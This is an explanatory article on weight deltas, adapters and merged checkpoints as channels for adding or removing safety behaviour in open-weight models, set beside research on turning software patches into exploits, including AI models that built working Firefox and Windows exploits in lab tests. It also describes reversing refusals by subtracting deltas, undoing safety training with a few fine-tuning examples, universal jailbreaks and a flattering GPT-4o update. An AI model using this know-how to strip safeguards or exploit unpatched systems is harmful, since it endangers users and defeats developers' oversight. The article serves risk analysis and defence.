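# Weight deltas as a channel for safety patches and safety removal in open-weight models

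## Deltas, adapters and merged checkpoints

A weight delta is the set of numbers obtained by subtracting the weights of one version of an AI model from those of another version with the same shape. People who adapt models sometimes publish a delta by itself, as a small add-on file, or already added into a complete model. Some deltas are safety patches, which are meant to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. Others weaken a model's refusals, either on purpose or as a side effect of training for something else, and this is called safety removal. Both kinds are applied the same way, by adding them to a model's weights. Software patches offer a parallel, since attackers have long compared programs before and after a fix to find the flaw it corrected.

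### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. Large models have billions of weights, which developers arrange in matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) and save to disk together as a checkpoint. The model's knowledge, manners and caution all depend on the same weights, and checkpoints are not designed to store them separately.

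During pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an immense body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and also use methods that reward good answers and penalise bad ones. This produces an instruct model, which follows instructions and usually declines harmful ones.

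*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) compares the pretrained and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the pretrained model scored 36.4 and the instruct model 80.5. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were much closer, at 66.8 and 72.9. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics also rose, from 56.6 to 86.5, which suggests that fine-tuning changes more than conduct.

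Refusal is one of the behaviours a model learns in this later training. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) treat a pretrained model as having no refusal behaviour, so whether the combined model refuses anything depends on what someone adds to it. Companies that run models on their own servers can back up trained refusals with filters on inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch such filters off. The user can also change the weights, which hold the trained refusals.

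The term "base model" has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. Many writers, including Bengio and colleagues, use it for the pretrained model. People who work with deltas and adapters also use it for whatever model receives the addition, which may be an instruct model. The second meaning is the useful one for discussing deltas, with "pretrained model" reserved for the model produced by the first stage of training.

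### What "open-weight" means

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The press often calls such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most releases leave out the training data and pipeline, so "open-weight" is more accurate. They describe openness as a spectrum that depends on what a developer releases and under which licence. Open-weight models made up more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) commercially available in 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

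A company can release the weights of a closed model later, but it cannot recall the copies of an open one. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It can publish a better version, but the old one stays in circulation, and as Tse and colleagues observe, an update to an open-weight model works only if the developers who build on the model choose to adopt it.

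### The delta

Write m for the model before a change and m′ for the model after it. The delta is then

Δ = m′ − m

with the subtraction done weight by weight. Lin and colleagues call this a "diff vector". Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call it a "task vector" when m is a pretrained model and m′ the same model after fine-tuning on some task. A model with a single two-by-two matrix is enough to show the operation:

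```
       m                   m′                  Δ
[ 0.50  −0.20 ]    [ 0.53  −0.14 ]    [  0.03   0.06 ]
[ 0.10   0.80 ]    [ 0.09   0.78 ]    [ −0.01  −0.02 ]
```

The top-left entry of Δ is 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03, and the other three entries are calculated the same way. Adding Δ to m gives back m′ exactly. Both models need the same architecture because each number in one must have a corresponding number in the same position in the other. For example, a matrix with two rows cannot be subtracted from one with three.

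Users can choose how strongly to apply a delta. Ilharco and colleagues write the edited model as θ + λτ, where θ is the model receiving the delta τ, and λ scales the delta. If θ is the pretrained model, λ = 1 produces the fine-tuned model, λ = 0.5 moves each weight half as far, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, on toxic internet comments. A classifier flagged 57% of the fine-tuned model's outputs as toxic, compared with 4.8% for the original model. Subtracting the delta from the original model reduced the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

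In the control, a random change of the same size in each layer left toxicity at 4.8%, so the effect came from the particular direction of the delta. GPT-2 is small and old, and toxic phrasing is a simpler trait than a trained refusal, which has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Still, the experiment shows that a list of weight differences can hold a behaviour in a form that people can strengthen, weaken or reverse without further training.

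### Adapters and LoRA

A delta from ordinary fine-tuning has one number for every weight in the model, so it is as large as the model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, one fine-tuned copy took up 350 gigabytes. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) addressed this storage problem. They suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model, and that a compact formula could express it.

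Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weight matrix W untouched and writes the change to it as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person training the adapter sets r, the rank, to a low number. The delta Δ above has rank 1, so it can be written as the product of one column, B = (3, −1), and one row, A = (0.01, 0.02). Multiplying each entry of B by each entry of A gives 0.03 and 0.06 in the top row and −0.01 and −0.02 in the bottom row, which are the entries of Δ.

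Storing B and A instead of Δ saves nothing for a two-by-two matrix, since together they hold four numbers, as many as Δ itself. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% of the full matrix. In general, B and A hold r(d + k) numbers, compared with d × k for the full matrix.

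Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Only A and B change during training. A constant, usually written α/r, scales the product. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix at rank 4 and cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on most of the benchmarks they tried, and for GPT-3 even a rank of one or two could suffice on the tasks they tested. A delta from full fine-tuning need not have low rank, and if it doesn't, two thin matrices can only approximate it.

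A file of this kind is called an adapter. Hu and colleagues used that word for an older technique that inserts extra layers into the network, but it now covers LoRA as well. In practice, an adapter comes with instructions for fitting it to a base model. For example, according to the documentation from the fine-tuning company Thinking Machines, *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model* takes a folder with a weights file and a configuration file, plus the name of the base model. Arazzi and colleagues count hundreds of thousands of adapters on public sites and compare their distribution to a software supply chain. A user downloads a finished adapter from a stranger and cannot inspect the data it was trained on.

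### Merging

A user can keep an adapter separate and load it beside the base model, which makes it easy to swap for another. The alternative is to do the addition once and save the result:

W′ = W + BA

The new matrix W′ has the same size as W, so the merged model runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA from W′ recovers W, to which a different adapter can then be added. A merged checkpoint is a full set of weights with one or more deltas added.

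The same arithmetic extends to several deltas at once. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing* (2025) writes the merged model as m + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + …, where m is the pretrained model and each delta Δ has its own coefficient λ. Averaging several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model is a special case in which the coefficients add up to one.

Because each delta is trained separately, deltas could interfere with one another when added together. Ilharco and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using deltas for eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs and reading digits. Models that combined two deltas kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. The best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%. They also found that deltas for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions, which is consistent with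 the low interference. The drop from two tasks to eight still suggests that some interference builds up.

They also used deltas from models that other people had published. For four text tasks, they found 427 compatible checkpoints on the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing models. Adding the most helpful delta to their own fine-tuned model raised average accuracy from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain is slight, but it required nothing from the publishers beyond the files they had already put online.

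### What each form of release gives away

The Hugging Face Hub classifies derived models by their relation to a base model. According to the *Hub documentation*, a model can be a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, which is compressed by storing each weight less precisely. The site infers the relation from information on the model's page, and uploaders can also set it themselves. For a merge, the uploader lists the models that went into it. The label thus depends on what the uploader declares, since the weights in a merged checkpoint don't include a record of the source models.

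| Form of release | What the files contain | What a user needs besides | What a recipient can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | Every weight of the new version | Nothing | The new weights, and the delta as well if the recipient has the earlier version |
| Separate delta | One difference for every weight | The exact base model | The entire change, but not the base model's weights |
| Adapter | Two thin matrices for each altered matrix (in LoRA), and a configuration file | The base model | The change, its rank and which matrices it alters |
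| Merged checkpoint | Every weight after the addition | Nothing | The finished weights, and the total change if the recipient has the base model, but not how much each ingredient contributed |

Separate deltas were briefly prominent in 2023 because of licensing. Meta had released its LLaMA models for non-commercial use, and those terms bound anyone who built on them. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), which announced a chat model built on LLaMA, prohibits commercial use, partly because of the inherited licence. LMSYS, a research group that fine-tuned LLaMA into a chat model named Vicuna, published the first version as delta weights on 30 March 2023 "to comply with the LLaMA model license". LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warned that the delta "cannot be used directly"; users had to get the original LLaMA weights and run a script that added the two together. The group switched to publishing merged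 weights with version 1.3, on 22 June 2023.

Releasing a delta let LMSYS share its own work without distributing Meta's. But a developer who publishes only complete checkpoints does not keep the delta private, because anyone who has the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can compute it. Lin and colleagues subtracted Meta's published pretrained Llama models from the published instruct versions, and used the resulting deltas in experiments on moving fine-tuning from one model version to another.

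Vicuna's script for applying its delta needed around 30 gigabytes of memory for the seven-billion-weight model, but a low-memory option kept the peak under 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop can provide. Subtracting one checkpoint of that size from another is a similar computation. A cryptographic signature on the files does not prevent this, because it shows who issued a file but leaves the contents readable.

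Subtracting checkpoints has limits, but they protect less than a developer might hope. A company that publishes an instruct model but not its pretrained base withholds the difference between them. Once it releases an updated instruct model with the same architecture, however, anyone who downloaded the old version can subtract it from the new one. If the company trained the new version from scratch, the result mixes the safety change with everything else that differs between the two training runs. Using quantized copies adds rounding errors. For a merged adapter, subtraction recovers the product BA but not the particular B and A that someone trained, because many pairs of thin matrices have the same product. This makes no practical difference, since the adapter affects the model's behavior only through that product.

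## What a published software patch reveals to attackers

Patch diffing, the comparison of a program before and after a security fix, is the software counterpart of subtracting one checkpoint from another. The differences show which code the developers changed, and an attacker can use them to work out what was wrong with the version that many people are still running. Weight deltas may not reveal as much, but researchers have been measuring what software patches reveal for almost two decades.

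Such flaws are called N-day vulnerabilities. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defines them as flaws that are already public but patched on only some systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The patch gap, the period in which an N-day attack can work, is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given system.

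Defenders used to have weeks to install a patch before attackers exploited the flaw it fixed, because few people had the skill to reverse-engineer one and the work was slow. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

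### How an added check points to the flaw

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues asked whether a computer could generate an exploit from a patch without human help. They focused on flaws where a program accepts inputs it cannot handle safely. Developers usually fix these flaws by adding a check that rejects the dangerous inputs. The check shows where the flaw is, and its condition shows which inputs trigger it. An input that fails the new check is therefore likely to be an exploit for the unpatched program.

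One example in the paper is a program that reads a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so they run from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and larger sums start again from 0. For the three highest inputs the result is 0 or 2, so the program reserves almost no memory instead of the large amount needed. The patch adds one line, which stops the program unless the result is greater than the input. An attacker who has the patch can solve for the inputs that fail this check and get exactly those three values, whereas someone trying random inputs on the old version would have to hit one of them among more than four billion.

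More formally, let P be the old program, P′ the patched one, and φ a rule that classifies a run of a program as safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x for which

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe

Brumley and colleagues used an existing comparison tool to list the checks that a patch had added. Their own software then turned each check, together with the steps leading up to it, into a logical formula, and a solver searched for an input that satisfied the formula. Finally, they ran that input on the old program. This step removes false leads, because comparison tools also list changes that make no difference, such as rewriting "i > 10" as "i − 1 > 9".

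They tried this on five Microsoft programs with real vulnerabilities, working without source code from the compiled files that Windows Update distributes. They produced an exploit for all five, including three flaws that had no public exploit they knew of. The fastest took 28 seconds, including the time to compare the two versions. The slowest took a little over six minutes when they used the quickest method for each flaw.

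An "exploit" here means any input that makes the program break the safety rule. Several of the first exploits only crashed the program, and taking control of it required repeated attempts. No single way of building the formula worked for all five flaws, and the method did not cover fixes that add no check, such as one that enlarges a block of memory. Brumley and colleagues did not claim that the method would work for every vulnerability. They argued that defenders should plan for capable attackers, and so "those who have received a patch should be considered armed with an exploit".

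### Measurements with language models

The 2008 system was a specialised tool for one family of flaws. Xiao and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could do the same job for a wider range of flaws and also build exploits that take control of the target.

The researchers started with 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. For each patch, they gave the model the source code changes, the name of the component, a severity rating from Firefox's developer, Mozilla, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. They withheld the security advisory and Mozilla's test for the fix, and the model had no internet access. The model first had to produce an input that crashed the old build but not the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into a working exploit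 and prove that it worked by reading a random secret from a file that the engine is supposed to keep out of reach.

Windows is a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The model received the old and new compiled files, a rough reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that differed, public files that match functions to their names, and Microsoft's short advisory. The 21 flaws were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and all dated from after the models' training data ended. A full exploit had to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

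The results for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, appear below with the rollout times that Xiao and colleagues quote for comparison.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Patches that led to a crash | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to the last crash | About 3 hours | Within 6 hours |
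| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Rollout time | Median of 19 days from public fix to release | 7 days to offer the update to 90% of devices, with a forced restart on day 11 |

The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. Older models did much worse at this final stage. Claude Opus 4.8 produced crashes for 11 of the Firefox patches and 15 of the Windows ones, but only two working exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

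The two rollout figures measure different delays. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as it enters the code repository, while ordinary users have to wait for the next release. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, but the release containing that fix came 18 days after Mozilla made the fix public. Windows users can install an update on the day Microsoft publishes it, but organisations usually roll it out to their machines in stages. Xiao and colleagues took their figures from Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages these stages, which they consider one of the faster arrangements. They estimate that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any device in such a fleet received the update.

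Microsoft publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had placed 14 of the 21 flaws in its two lowest categories, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14. Ratings based on a human expert's time and patience may therefore lead administrators to prioritize the wrong patches.

These results come from laboratory tests that a company ran on its own models with their misuse safeguards switched off. The Firefox tests used only the JavaScript engine, and an attacker would still have to deal with the rest of the browser. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The study timed only one step of an attack, though it is the step that a shortage of experts used to delay most.

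University researchers have found much the same with other companies' models. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patches for 100 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. It triggered 56 of the flaws in the first run, at an average of 19 minutes and $4 per flaw, and 64 over repeated runs. A kernel crash counted as triggering a flaw, which falls short of exploiting it. The agent triggered 52% of the flaws patched after the model's training data ended and 59% of those patched earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, so recall of published exploits probably explains little of the agent's success. It triggered 29% of race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in time, compared with 64.5% of the other flaws.

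Better models account for much of the progress. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model could demonstrate a known flaw in a JavaScript package from the fix alone. With plain prompting, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 19.5% of cases, and the much newer Qwen3.7-Plus in 77.9%. The paper's own system, which revises its prompts after each failure, raised Qwen3.7-Plus's success rate only to 85.3%.

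### Where patch diffing falls short

Other experiments have been less favorable to attackers. *Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave an AI agent the old and new compiled versions of 20 packages from Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, without source code or security advisories. In 10 cases, the agent found the function that the security fix had changed. In six others, the diffing tool or the program that ranked its output missed the relevant function, so it never reached the model. In another, the pipeline left out the surrounding code, and in the remaining three the model had the information it needed but reached the wrong conclusion. None of the runs produced a crash. The agent also examined five pairs of packages without a security fix and correctly reported no vulnerabilities.

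A fix is harder to find when an update also contains hundreds of unrelated changes. The 20 updates changed 1,410 functions in total, and 496 of them were in one package that jumped several versions at once. David and Gervais therefore recommend comparing adjacent versions, which an attacker can often do because distributors publish their updates one by one.

Xiao and colleagues used the same diffing tool for their Windows tests, with far better results. Their model had function names and Microsoft's advisory to narrow the search, and it could run any code on a test machine. David and Gervais limited their agent to a fixed set of harmless tests because they wanted it to explain each patch, not to write an exploit. The absence of crashes in their study is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do. The six misses by the diffing stage are better evidence, because even a much stronger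 model cannot analyse code it never receives.

The largest trial, *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), tested a system that takes an entry from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (known as CVEs), installs the affected software and tries to produce a working exploit. The system succeeded with 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%), at an average of $2.77 each. All the software had public source code, and the system could use the patch and security advisories where these existed.

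The 51% success rate is better read as a minimum for an attacker with a newer model and a larger budget. The system ran on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI models from early 2025, with a limit of $5 and 45 minutes per attempt. In 198 of the 413 failures, it reached one of those limits in all three attempts, often while still trying to get the software to run. It also rejected some valid exploits. When the researchers checked 50 of the reported failures by hand, they found 12 valid exploits among them. All 50 of the reported successes they checked were genuine.

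Tests of CVE-Genie also give a rough measure of how much the patch contributes. Ullah and colleagues took 15 flaws that the system could reproduce reliably with full information, then withheld parts of that information. The system reproduced 10 without the patch, often failing because it used up its budget searching unrelated code. It reproduced 11 without the advisories, and nine with only the short public description. The sample is small and the cases were easy, but the results suggest that the patch helps mainly by showing where to look, and that the advisories and descriptions also reveal a good deal.

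### Attacks that come before the patch

The much-quoted mean time to exploit a vulnerability does not measure patch diffing in real attacks, though it may seem to. Mandiant, now part of Google, estimated it at −7 days for 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

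The number is negative because many attacks began before a patch existed, so they could not have relied on patch diffing. These attacks also pull the average down sharply. If attackers exploit two flaws 20 days after the patch and a third 61 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though two of the three attacks came after the patch. A growing share of zero-day attacks would lower the average even if patch diffing had not become faster.

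Attackers exploit some flaws both before and after a patch is released. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches and three more did so afterwards. The later groups may have studied the patches or copied the earlier attacks, and we can't tell which from the timing alone. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. The strongest laboratory results date from 2026, so the 2025 record neither confirms nor refutes them.

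### Getting patches to users sooner

Brumley and colleagues mainly concluded that staggered updates let whoever receives a patch early attack computers that have not yet had the chance to download it. Vendors stagger updates partly to avoid a surge of traffic, and at the time it took about 24 hours for 80% of the computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch. An exploit took minutes to produce, and the Slammer worm had already spread to most vulnerable machines within minutes.

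They discussed three remedies. A vendor could obfuscate the patch by changing so much of the program that the important difference is hard to find. The Ubuntu results suggest that extra changes do make it harder to find, but a better tool could compare what the code does instead of how it is written, and heavy obfuscation may slow the program for legitimate users. Obfuscation also doesn't suit open-source software, whose developers need to read each other's changes. They can be vague about the reason for a change, but this offers limited protection. Pu and colleagues' agent still triggered six of 13 flaws whose patch descriptions did not mention a problem, compared with six of eight whose descriptions explained how to trigger the flaw.

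Vendors could also distribute the patch encrypted and publish the key once most users have downloaded it. The key is tiny, so it can reach everyone at nearly the same time, and no one can study the patch before others can install it. Offline computers still won't receive the key. Everyone else has to wait to install a fix they have already downloaded, which leaves them vulnerable if someone is exploiting the flaw in the meantime. Mandiant's figures suggest that such exploitation is common.

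The remaining proposal was to deliver patches faster, for instance by letting users' computers pass them to one another. Brumley and colleagues doubted that even this would be fast enough, and it doesn't help a machine that is switched off.

All three remedies deal with delivery, but much of the patch gap arises at other stages. Tran and colleagues examined 26,803 catalogued vulnerabilities with public fixes and found that developers had committed the fix before official disclosure in 97.1% of cases. The median interval was 18 days and the mean 147, during which an attacker watching the repository could know more than the people running the software. Pu and colleagues note that fixes to the Linux kernel often take dozens of days, and occasionally more than six months, to reach the versions people use. Installation adds to the delay. WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes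 the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the business devices in a sample had installed an update two weeks after its release.

Vendors have begun to shorten these delays. Mozilla now issues minor Firefox releases roughly weekly instead of monthly. Microsoft now advises organisations to defer Windows updates for less than three days, then set a deadline of at most one day and a grace period of at most two, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026). Even this schedule can leave machines unpatched for days when exploits take hours, and hospitals and factories often cannot restart their equipment so quickly. Xiao and colleagues consider it more durable to reduce the number of flaws that need patching. They propose rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors and adding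 protections that block whole classes of exploit.

The number of patches is rising steeply for now. Microsoft fixed 570 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update and about 972 in September's, according to figures quoted in *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026). October's total was 1,413, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). Schneier, a security expert, attributes the increase to AI tools that find flaws, and sees it as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers.

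A software patch protects the people who install it. For everyone else, the flaw remains, and attackers can now use the patch to find it. Withholding the patch would be no better, since these users would still be exposed to anyone who had found the flaw independently. The vendor does control the order in which users receive the patch. If it offers the patch to a tenth of them first, any attacker in that group gets a head start on the rest.

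## How far the comparison holds for model weights

Some researchers already speak of patching models. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose small safety updates that vendors could distribute between major releases, much as software companies do. If the resemblance extends to attackers, each update would also help people misuse the version it replaces. That conclusion rests on five premises:

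1. Publishing an updated model discloses how it differs from the old one.
2. The difference shows what the developer changed about safety.
3. People can reuse the difference on other models.
4. Copies without the update stay in use.
5. Someone gains by exploiting those copies.

The first premise needs no experiment when a developer publishes two full checkpoints of the same shape, since anyone can subtract one from the other. The objection is that some fixes don't change the weights. Arif and colleagues' patch is a short learned prefix placed before the user's input, and it increases the parameter count of Meta's LLaMA-2 by only 0.003%. Anyone who receives the prefix can study it, but a company that adds a filter on its own servers publishes nothing. The remaining premises depend on evidence, and the last also depends on who is running the model.

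### What the difference reveals

An attacker can work backwards from the new check in a patched program to the dangerous inputs. The equivalent goal for a model is to find a request that the old version answers unsafely and the new version answers safely. But a delta consists of up to billions of small changes, each of which may affect the answers to many unrelated requests, so it contains no check to work backwards from.

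In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviews one-page summaries of weight changes. Its instructions warn that most entries are noise, because training changes a model a little everywhere, and that the evidence "cannot show under what condition a behaviour occurs". An attacker would most want to know that condition.

Comparing how the two versions behave is more promising. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) defined a "snapshot attacker", who queries a language model before and after an update to learn about the data the update added. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible next words. The differences can reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even when the test text is unrelated.

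The clearest measurements come from unlearning, the removal of chosen data's influence from a model. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, fitted 256 small classifiers, deleted a random tenth of each one's data and tested whether an attacker could identify the deleted records. The attacker did no better than chance with only the version from after the deletion. With the versions from before and after, the attack ranked a deleted record above a comparison record about 95% of the time when 250 records were deleted at once, and almost always when only one was. The researchers had deliberately let the classifiers memorise their data, so there was a lot of information to leak.

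Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found a similar leak in language models. They fine-tuned a model on a set of texts, then made a second version by repeating the fine-tuning without a tenth of them. Their attack tries to complete the deleted texts by exaggerating the difference between the two versions' predictions:

log q = log p_new + w (log p_old − log p_new)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two versions give to a possible next word, q is the score, and w sets the degree of exaggeration. If the old version gives a word a probability of 0.2 and the new one 0.1, setting w to 2 produces a score of 0.4. On one standard benchmark, the old version of Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed 10.1% of the deleted texts exactly. Using both versions raised this to 22.4%. For the larger Llama 2 7B, the rate rose less, from 38.4% to 43.8%.

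The attacker in this test already knew the first half of each text. A refusal also differs in kind from a memorised passage. These results make it plausible that a safety update reveals which topics it covers, but they do not show that it reveals which harmful requests the old version still answers.

Real updates also tend to mix several changes. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* is a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights. Microsoft used 110,000 examples about safety and non-compliance, and about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where it had found the original biased. It published the full checkpoint, so anyone who has R1 can calculate the delta. That delta combines stricter treatment of harmful requests with freer discussion of subjects that R1 avoided, and the two changes can't be told apart from the numbers alone.

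An attacker may not need the update, because anyone who can query the old version can look for its weaknesses directly. The update at best narrows the search. To estimate how much a software patch helps, Ullah and colleagues withheld it from their system. A similar test for models would give two groups of testers the same old version, show only one group the update, and compare what they find. No one appears to have published such a test.

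### Reuse, old copies and motives

A delta is made for one particular set of weights, and it may not carry over to another model that uses the corresponding weights differently. Only experiments can settle how often this matters. The broader worry that a single delta could change the behaviour of a whole family of models depends on deltas working across different models, but an attack on old copies of the same model does not.

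There is better evidence that old copies stay in use. Xu, Li and colleagues (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models on one's own hardware. They counted 152,137 addresses that answered requests from strangers. For each of five security fixes to Ollama, they rechecked the addresses that had been running a version without it at the end of the study. Depending on the fix, 0.43–2.90% had upgraded and 30–65% had disappeared.

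These figures describe the serving program, and people may treat the models themselves differently. The scans also recorded which models each server offered. At least one server offered Llama 3 on 360 of the 362 days with data. Under its default name, Llama 3 accounted for about 515,000 daily observations over the year, compared with 655,000 for the default version of its successor, Llama 3.2. Offering a model doesn't mean that anyone uses it, but old versions were clearly still available.

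Turnover reduces the number of old copies even when nobody updates them. Half of the addresses were visible for five days or fewer. The share of servers without a particular 2025 fix fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers left and new ones arrived with newer software. But a determined user can keep an old copy indefinitely.

A more serious objection to the premise about motives is that people with the weights have easier options. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can also undo safety training. Someone who can do this has little reason to study a patch for clues. The premise is more convincing when a model is deployed so that people can use it but not change it.

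### A closed model behind an interface

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can update a model without disclosing the delta. It can also replace a version for every user, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the overly flattering GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025 and had recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

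In this case the update caused the problem and returning to the older version fixed it, whereas a software patch usually fixes a problem in the older version. OpenAI could switch users to either version because they had no copies of their own.

Closed models have weaknesses too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many topics) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But the companies can fix such weaknesses centrally, and the patch gap ends for all users when the old version goes offline.

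Outsiders can still compare the answers of two versions while both are available. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. It found undocumented changes, but only in style. For example, the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

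They also tested the approach on models with known changes. It detected harmful advice from a model trained on risky financial tips, although this advice appeared in only 3.4% of the test comparisons. It missed another model's hidden assumption that the user was female, because the assumption never appeared in the answers. Comparing outputs can therefore expose a change to safety in a closed model if the prompts happen to elicit it. Once the company withdraws the old version, the discovery does little to enable misuse.

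### An open-weight model that a company hosts

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own hardware. The developer publishes the new weights, the host decides when to switch, and users can send requests but cannot alter the model. This arrangement is the closest match to ordinary software. Between publication and the switch, a user can download both versions, compare them, and try whatever the old version still allows on the live service.

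The cost of hardware gives such a user a motive to look for gaps in a hosted service. At two bytes per weight, DeepSeek-R1 takes up more than 1.3 terabytes, far more than a normal computer's memory can hold. Tse and colleagues argue that at the frontier, the need for computing power and expertise concentrates the risk of modified models among well-resourced actors. Without those resources, though, the user would also struggle to run the old and new versions for comparison, and might have to rely on someone else's findings.

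Hosts don't necessarily adopt a safer version of a model when one is publicly available. MAI-DS-R1 is Microsoft's safety-trained variant of DeepSeek R1. According to the *Microsoft AI* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hosting companies, no provider has served it since 12 December 2025. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, a catalogue page for a later version of DeepSeek's own model, carries a warning about R1's alignment. The hosts may have had good reasons for not serving MAI-DS-R1, such as low demand, and it was not an official fix from DeepSeek.

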